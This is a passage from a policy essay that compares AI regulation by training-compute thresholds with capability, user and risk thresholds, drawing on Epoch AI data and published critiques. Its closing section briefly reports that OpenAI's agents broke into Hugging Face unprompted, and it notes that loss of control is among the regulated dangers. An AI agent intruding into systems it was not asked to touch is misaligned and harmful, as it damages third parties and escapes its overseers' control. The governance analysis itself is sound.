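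A regulator who adopted all these fixes would need to know how a developer built its model as well as how much compute it used. A cloud company can count a customer's chips, but it can't easily tell whether the customer is distilling another model or expanding an old one. Pistillo and Villalobos derive each compute saving from experiments that weren't designed to measure it, and little is known about how the savings combine.

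### Do the most capable models still use the most compute?

A defender of thresholds can accept all of this and still argue that models trained with less compute are mostly copies. On this view, a dangerous ability will first appear in a model trained with a very large amount of compute, so a threshold will alert regulators in time even if it misses the lower-compute models that follow. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes this pattern in three periods, which it calls early scaling, reasoning and agentic. In each, a leading laboratory made an advance and others then worked out how to reproduce it.

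The reply is fairly convincing when applied to companies. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and argues that better efficiency probably can't make up for a gap that large. Companies use much of their compute for experiments, which let them discover methods like reasoning training before anyone else.

It holds up less well for individual models, which the thresholds apply to. SemiAnalysis dates one of its three periods from the arrival of reasoning. The model that began that period, o1, took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP by Epoch AI's speculative estimate, which is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 but below the American one of 10^26. In August 2025 GPT-5 had the highest score in the table above, and it was also between the two thresholds. GPT-4.5 was far above both but was "widely seen as disappointing", according to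 Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* If either o1 or GPT-5 had been the first dangerous model, the EU's threshold would have flagged it but the American one would not.

The results for 2026 support the reply more, though they are incomplete. In September, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* listed GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol as the three highest-scoring models, all closed and from American companies with a great deal of compute. Since January, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, or about eight points on the index. In April, Kimi K2.6 scored 152 and GPT-5.5 scored 158.

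Epoch AI's data include no training compute figures for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, so outsiders can't check whether these models exceeded 10^26 FLOP. There are reasons to expect that the newest ones did. In September 2025 Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, because reasoning training would soon become expensive to scale and OpenAI was adding many more chips. Epoch AI also projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027. But in mid-2026 the largest training run it knew of was still that of Grok 4, a year-old model that GPT-5 had outperformed within a month.

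Even if the threshold catches the first dangerous model, a four-month lag leaves regulators little time to prepare for the next ones. If the European Commission responded by lowering its threshold, the usual three-month objection period alone would take up most of that time. The Commission could designate a particular model more quickly, but only after learning that it existed, and by then the model's weights might already be public.

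## What the cases share, and how well compute tracks dangerous generality

Between 2023 and 2026, governments and campaigners adopted or proposed the following triggers for rules on very capable AI.

| Case | Dangers named | Quantity measured | Threshold | Legal effect | Who may change it | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Weapons of mass destruction, hacking, evading human control | Training compute | 10^26 operations (10^23 for biological models) | Report to Commerce | Secretary of Commerce | Revoked January 2025 |
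| EU AI Act | "Systemic risk", including weapons, hacking and loss of control | Training compute; capability or reach if the Commission designates a model | 10^25 FLOP | Test the model, reduce risks, report incidents | European Commission, unless Parliament or the member states object | In force, with fines possible since August |
| Export rule of January 2025 | Weapons, military use, hacking, surveillance | Training compute of closed models | 10^26 operations, or the largest open model if higher | Licence to send weights abroad | Bureau of Industry and Security | Abandoned May 2025 |
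| Letter to Anthropic | No details given | None | None; it named two models | Licence before any foreigner could use them | Commerce | Lifted 30 June 2026 |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Weapons, hacking, evading control | Training compute, then revenue | 10^26 operations | Publish a risk framework, report incidents | State legislatures | California's in force; New York's starts in January |
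| FRONTIER Act | Much the same as California's | Training compute, then revenue and AI spending | 10^26 operations | Reports, audits, emergency suspension | Under Secretary of Commerce, upwards only | Bill in the House |
| Executive Order 14409 | Hacking | Score on a cyber test | Classified | None; review is voluntary | National security officials | In force |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Extinction through superintelligence | Training compute | 10^22 FLOP for approval, 10^24 for a ban | Inspection or prohibition | Technical body, with American and Chinese consent | Proposal |

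Nearly all of these texts describe a danger in words and then attach duties to a numerical threshold. Executive Order 14409 is the clearest exception. In the other texts, the threshold has no connection to the danger unless the drafters add one, which they can do by exempting developers of harmless models above it or by letting officials include dangerous models below it.

Only the AI Act clearly does both, since a provider can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold. Executive Order 14110 left the connection to the Secretary of Commerce, who never made it. California's SB 53 makes the connection only above its threshold, where a large developer must assess its model's dangers. The Commission could consider designating the hypothetical nerve-agent model, but SB 53 gives California's officials no way to bring it under the law, however strong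 the evidence.

If a rule has no way to correct its compute threshold, it works only as well as compute predicts danger. For compute to predict danger, more compute has to make models more capable, more capable models have to be more general, and more general models have to be riskier.

### From compute to capability

Models trained with more compute tend to score higher. Epoch AI's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* reports that above 10^24 FLOP, each tenfold increase goes with a gain of about 12 percentage points on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard maths problems, the gain is about 17 points, but the trend is much noisier. The American threshold is ten times the European one, so by this trend a model at the American threshold would score about 12 points higher on GPQA Diamond than one at the European threshold. OpenAI's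 o1 outscored GPT-4o by more than twice that margin with perhaps 10% more compute. Epoch AI left o1 and many other top models out of the trend because it had no compute estimates for them.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index gives a broader view by combining 41 benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI describes general capability as strongly correlated with both training compute and release date. Because newer models use better methods as well as more compute, a simple comparison across many years overstates the effect of compute.

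The link is much weaker among models of similar age. In a sample of eight models released between July 2024 and January 2026, the correlation between the logarithm of training compute and the index score, both from Epoch AI, is about −0.1, which is effectively zero. The eight are Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-R1, Grok 3, GPT-4.5, Grok 4, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The sample is small, some of the compute figures are speculative, and three of the models come from Chinese developers known for efficiency, so a full sample might well show a positive link. But regulators mostly have to compare models of about the same age, and compute seems to be a poor guide for that.

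Capabilities have also improved faster without a matching acceleration in training compute. Epoch AI finds that the best index score rose almost twice as fast from April 2024 as it had before. The change came roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth was steady, compute alone can't explain the faster improvement.

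Researchers doubted compute thresholds before reasoning models appeared. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) pointed to small models that beat much larger ones. Llama 3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperformed BLOOM 176B with only 4.5% as many parameters. On a public leaderboard for open models, the best daily scores among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of 39% to 77% in about two years.

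This evidence is weaker against compute thresholds than it looks, because Hooker compares models by parameter count, while the laws count training operations. A small model can use more compute than a large one if it is trained on far more text. Epoch AI's figure for the smallest Llama 3 model is 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, compared with 5.8 × 10^23 for BLOOM, which has 22 times as many parameters. A size limit like the one in Executive Order 14110's definition would treat these two models very differently, while a compute threshold would treat them as about equal. The leaderboard also compares models by parameter count, although better data and methods surely explain much of the rise.

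Hooker and two defenders of compute thresholds, Heim and Koessler, cite the same estimate that improvements made after pre-training can help a model as much as 5 to 20 times the training compute would. For a model at the EU's threshold, that would be like training with between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP, a range that includes the American threshold. Hooker concludes that counting training operations leaves out too much. Heim and Koessler think it unlikely that such improvements would let a model skip several generations of scaling, and they expect the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually.

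OpenAI previewed o1 soon after both papers. Later estimates of the gain from reasoning centre on a factor of ten, so Heim and Koessler were about right on the typical size, but much of that gain came in one step. They had also suggested that regulators could leave a margin of about an order of magnitude for future improvements. With that margin, the American threshold would have been 10^25, the same as the EU's.

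### From capability to generality

Models that do well on one test usually do well on others. If every ability needed its own training, compute would be a bad sign of generality. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.90 between individual benchmarks and its index, though the lowest was only 0.46. Part of the correlation is automatic, because the index includes each benchmark.

Hooker's criticism of scaling gives a reason to expect larger models to be more general. Small models already learn the common patterns in their training data, so most of the gain from a larger model is on rare ones. Hooker considers this an inefficient way to learn a small fraction of the data. Even if it is, a model that can handle the rare cases in every field is more general than one that can handle only the common ones. The rare material presumably also includes detailed knowledge of how to make weapons.

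Reasoning training has probably weakened the link between compute and generality, because it helps most on tasks where a computer can check the answer. If so, an operation used for pre-training broadens a model's abilities more than one used for reinforcement learning, yet the AI Act and SB 53 add the two together. As developers put a larger share of their compute into reasoning training, models with the same total may have a narrower range of abilities.

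A single threshold also treats different kinds of models unequally. Hooker notes that models for code and biology typically need less compute than other language models, and that multilingual models need more for each language they cover. A model that serves fifty languages could therefore exceed the threshold while a stronger English-only model stays below it.

Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP includes three video generators, OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3, though the compute estimates for them are speculative. Under the EU guidelines, a text-to-video model trained with that much compute is probably general-purpose. The Act would then presume that all three match the capabilities of the most advanced models, although their providers would have a good case for rebutting this. DeepSeek-R1, which can write software and answer hard science questions, is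 below the threshold.

A score like Epoch AI's index would measure generality more directly than compute does. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may score low on it despite being very capable in their own field. For a law about dangerous generality, that is mostly an advantage, since other rules can deal with narrow tools. But the score is available only after training, and it depends on the choice of benchmarks.

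### From generality to risk

Whether a capable, general model does harm depends heavily on the world around it, including whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. Heim and Koessler add that greater ability can reduce some risks, because a more accurate and robust model makes fewer mistakes, but they say nobody has the data to tell whether this benefit outweighs the extra harm from people relying on the model more.

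Hooker objects that the thresholds ignore harm that is already happening. Larger models tend to produce more toxic text and leak more private training data, but these problems also appear in models trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP. A law aimed only at catastrophe can leave them to other rules. That is harder under the AI Act, because its recital on systemic risk also covers bias and privacy.

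Regulators in older industries often set limits on risk itself. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives two examples. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Each standard combines how bad a harm is with how likely it is.

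California's law specifies how much harm counts as catastrophic but gives no probability beyond requiring the risk to be "foreseeable and material". Each large developer therefore decides for itself what probability is too high. The FRONTIER Act doesn't give its outside verifiers a probability either, so two competent verifiers could disagree about the same model while both following the law.

### Compute against the alternatives

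Heim and Koessler accept most of these weaknesses but argue that the alternatives are worse for a first filter. In what they call a first-pass ranking, they graded eleven metrics, including the following six.

| Metric | Correlation with risk | Ease of measurement | Difficulty of circumvention | Known before training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Low to medium | High | Medium | Yes |
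| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes |
| Capability tests | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No |
| Effective compute | Medium to high | Medium | Medium | No |
| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | High | No |
| Risk estimates | High | Low | Medium | Yes |

These grades are judgements. Training compute scores better than the alternatives on the practical criteria, but gets only "medium" on the most important criterion. Its "high" for difficulty of circumvention now seems too high, given how much ability developers can add through distillation or extra reasoning.

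Effective compute is an attempt to correct the measure by adjusting training compute for better methods. It is the amount of compute a model would have needed to reach the same performance with older methods. Heim and Koessler think companies can use it internally, but they advise against putting it in law because researchers don't agree on which performance to compare. The later estimates of efficiency gains support their caution, since they range from twofold to fiftyfold a year and a regulator could reach very different results depending on the rate chosen.

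They also propose that the cruder the metric, the lighter and less final the duties attached to it should be. Reporting under Executive Order 14110 fits that principle well. The AI Act fits it fairly well, because a provider can contest its model's classification and the Code of Practice can vary the safeguards with test results. MIRI's ban fits it poorly, because it attaches the most severe consequence to a crude metric. Compute is no better a measure of danger even if, as MIRI argues, a ban has to work the first time.

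Koessler and colleagues also use compute to select models for scrutiny and capability thresholds to decide when a developer needs more safeguards. Ideally, the second decision would rest on a risk threshold, but estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable. They therefore recommend that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, for example how far a model may raise the chance of a successful biological attack. Companies would then work out which abilities would push the risk past that limit and rely mainly on tests for them. Koessler and colleagues concede that this method gives companies a reason to produce low risk estimates.

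If compute and capability thresholds serve different purposes, a legislature can use both. SB 53 comes fairly close to using each for its proper purpose. Executive Order 14409 uses a capability test even as the first filter, so officials must rely on developers to volunteer models for testing.

The remaining disagreement with Hooker is about whether compute is good enough even for the first step, choosing which models to test. Later tests can clear a harmless model above the threshold, but they aren't applied to models below it, even dangerous ones. This favours a low threshold, and 10^26 is a weak filter because GPT-5 probably fell below it while leading the field. However, a lower threshold would mean testing more models.

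### How many models the lines catch

Kumar and Manning forecast that number in April 2025. They assumed the world's AI compute would grow about 4.1-fold a year, a compromise between a detailed forecast of 3.4 and a historical rate of 6.3. They allotted 40% of that compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. Based on past patterns, they assumed about 90% of the training compute would go to models within a factor of ten of the year's largest. They then drew models at random until each size group had used up its share of the compute, and ran the simulation 1,000 times.

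| Threshold | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP, total so far | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 FLOP, total so far | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10^27 FLOP, total so far | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest, new that year | 15 (6–29) | 15 (7–35) |

The ranges are 90% intervals. Kumar and Manning tested the method on the counts for 2020 to 2023, and the true figures all fell inside their intervals. But they had fitted the model to data from 2017 to 2023, so this is weaker evidence than a successful forecast of unseen years would be. The number of models a regulator would supervise also differs from these totals, because some models never reach the EU market and a company that heavily modifies someone else's model could add to the count.

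Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects a similar number, about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027. Its slow and fast scenarios give about 10 and 80 for the same date, and its central projection passes 200 by 2030. Both forecasts rely on Epoch AI's database of notable models, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that it thought were below but could not rule out. It rates only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision. Its estimate for Mistral Large, 1.1 × 10^25, is so close to the EU's threshold that an error of about 10% could mean the model is actually below it.

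Published statements conflict on whether any model has passed 10^26, mostly because they date from different times. Those from 2024 predate Grok 3, which Epoch AI identifies as the first model to pass it. Epoch AI's estimates for Grok 3, based on xAI's hardware and training time, have ranged from 3.5 × 10^26 to 4.6 × 10^26. Even the lower estimate would have to be 3.5 times too high for Grok 3 to fall below the threshold, so at least one model has passed it. Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, very probably has too.

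GPT-4.5 is harder to place because estimates of its training compute fall on both sides of the American threshold. Epoch AI's list from mid-2025 gives 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, but a later figure is 3.8 × 10^26, about six times as much. The earlier estimate was apparently based on GPT-4.5's test scores and the later one on OpenAI's chips. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI estimates a model's compute from how much other models needed for similar scores. This method underestimates compute for models that score poorly for the compute they used and overestimates it for efficient ones.

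Epoch AI tested the method on models whose compute it knew and found that the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high. Training Qwen 2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold. These estimates also can't be used as evidence that compute predicts capability, because the method relies on that assumption.

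Outsiders' counts of models above a compute threshold may become less accurate. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the most capable systems are the least transparent, with developers increasingly withholding parameter counts and dataset sizes. A regulator that can demand a company's records doesn't have this problem, but the public can't tell whether the forecast of 24 to 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2026 was right.

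Growth in training runs has also changed which models the thresholds target, though the thresholds themselves have stayed the same. In 2024, Heim and Koessler described the American threshold as aimed at models beyond the frontier and the EU's as aimed at models on it. They called a threshold below the frontier "a very cautious approach". The largest known training run is now 5 × 10^26 operations, which puts the American threshold at the frontier and the EU's below it, in the range they called very cautious.

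Tying the threshold to the largest model would stop this drift. In Kumar and Manning's forecast, setting it at a tenth of the largest run's compute also keeps the regulator's workload fairly steady. With Grok 4 as the largest model, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. GPT-5, at 6.6 × 10^25, would be above it, while o1 and every open Chinese model discussed here would probably be below. A very large training run with disappointing results could also raise the threshold above the compute used to train better models.

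Hooker proposes a different moving line, which would cover the top 5 to 10% of models each year on an index that includes compute, general performance and tests for specific dangers. The EU similarly sets its poverty line at 60% of median income, so the line rises with wages. A relative line suits that definition of poverty, but whether a model can make a nerve agent doesn't depend on how it ranks against other models. A percentile also depends on which models a regulator counts. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP in May 2025, but only 156 met its criteria for notable models. The top 5% would be about 16 models in the larger group or 8 in the smaller.

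### What no trigger measures

Even an accurate score for general capability would leave out how independently a model acts, how people deploy it, what safeguards it has and what its developer wants. No numerical trigger in force or proposed measures these factors directly.

Autonomy comes closest to being included. A more autonomous model would probably score higher on the NSA's cyber test, but a test in which models attack on command would not have predicted that OpenAI's agents would break into Hugging Face unprompted. The European Commission may consider autonomy when it designates a model, but it can designate only models it already knows about.

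Deployment matters because people rarely use a model on its own. Hooker notes that many products pass a task through several models in sequence, and that the laws do not settle whether to add the models' operations together. Counting users would capture part of the effect of deployment, and the AI Act tries to do this with its criterion of 10,000 business users. Heim and Koessler note that the number of users correlates with accidents and, to some extent, misuse, but may not correlate with misalignment or with the theft of a model before release.

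Compute thresholds also leave out safeguards, and this omission is more deliberate. Hooker describes two models trained with the same number of operations, only one of which has had safety training, and objects that a threshold treats them as equally risky. It does, but that is probably right for a first filter, because people can remove safeguards. Safeguards should be considered later, when deciding what a developer must do. Of the cases in the table, only the letter to Anthropic was apparently based on a failed safeguard.

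A developer's intent is the hardest of these to observe. Researchers switched MegaSyn from designing medicines to designing poisons by changing its goal, which measuring its size would not have revealed. MIRI's draft treaty addresses intent only by presuming it. Under the other compute thresholds, a laboratory that openly pursues superintelligence has the same duties as a company that wants a better office assistant, if their models used the same amount of compute and their finances are similar.
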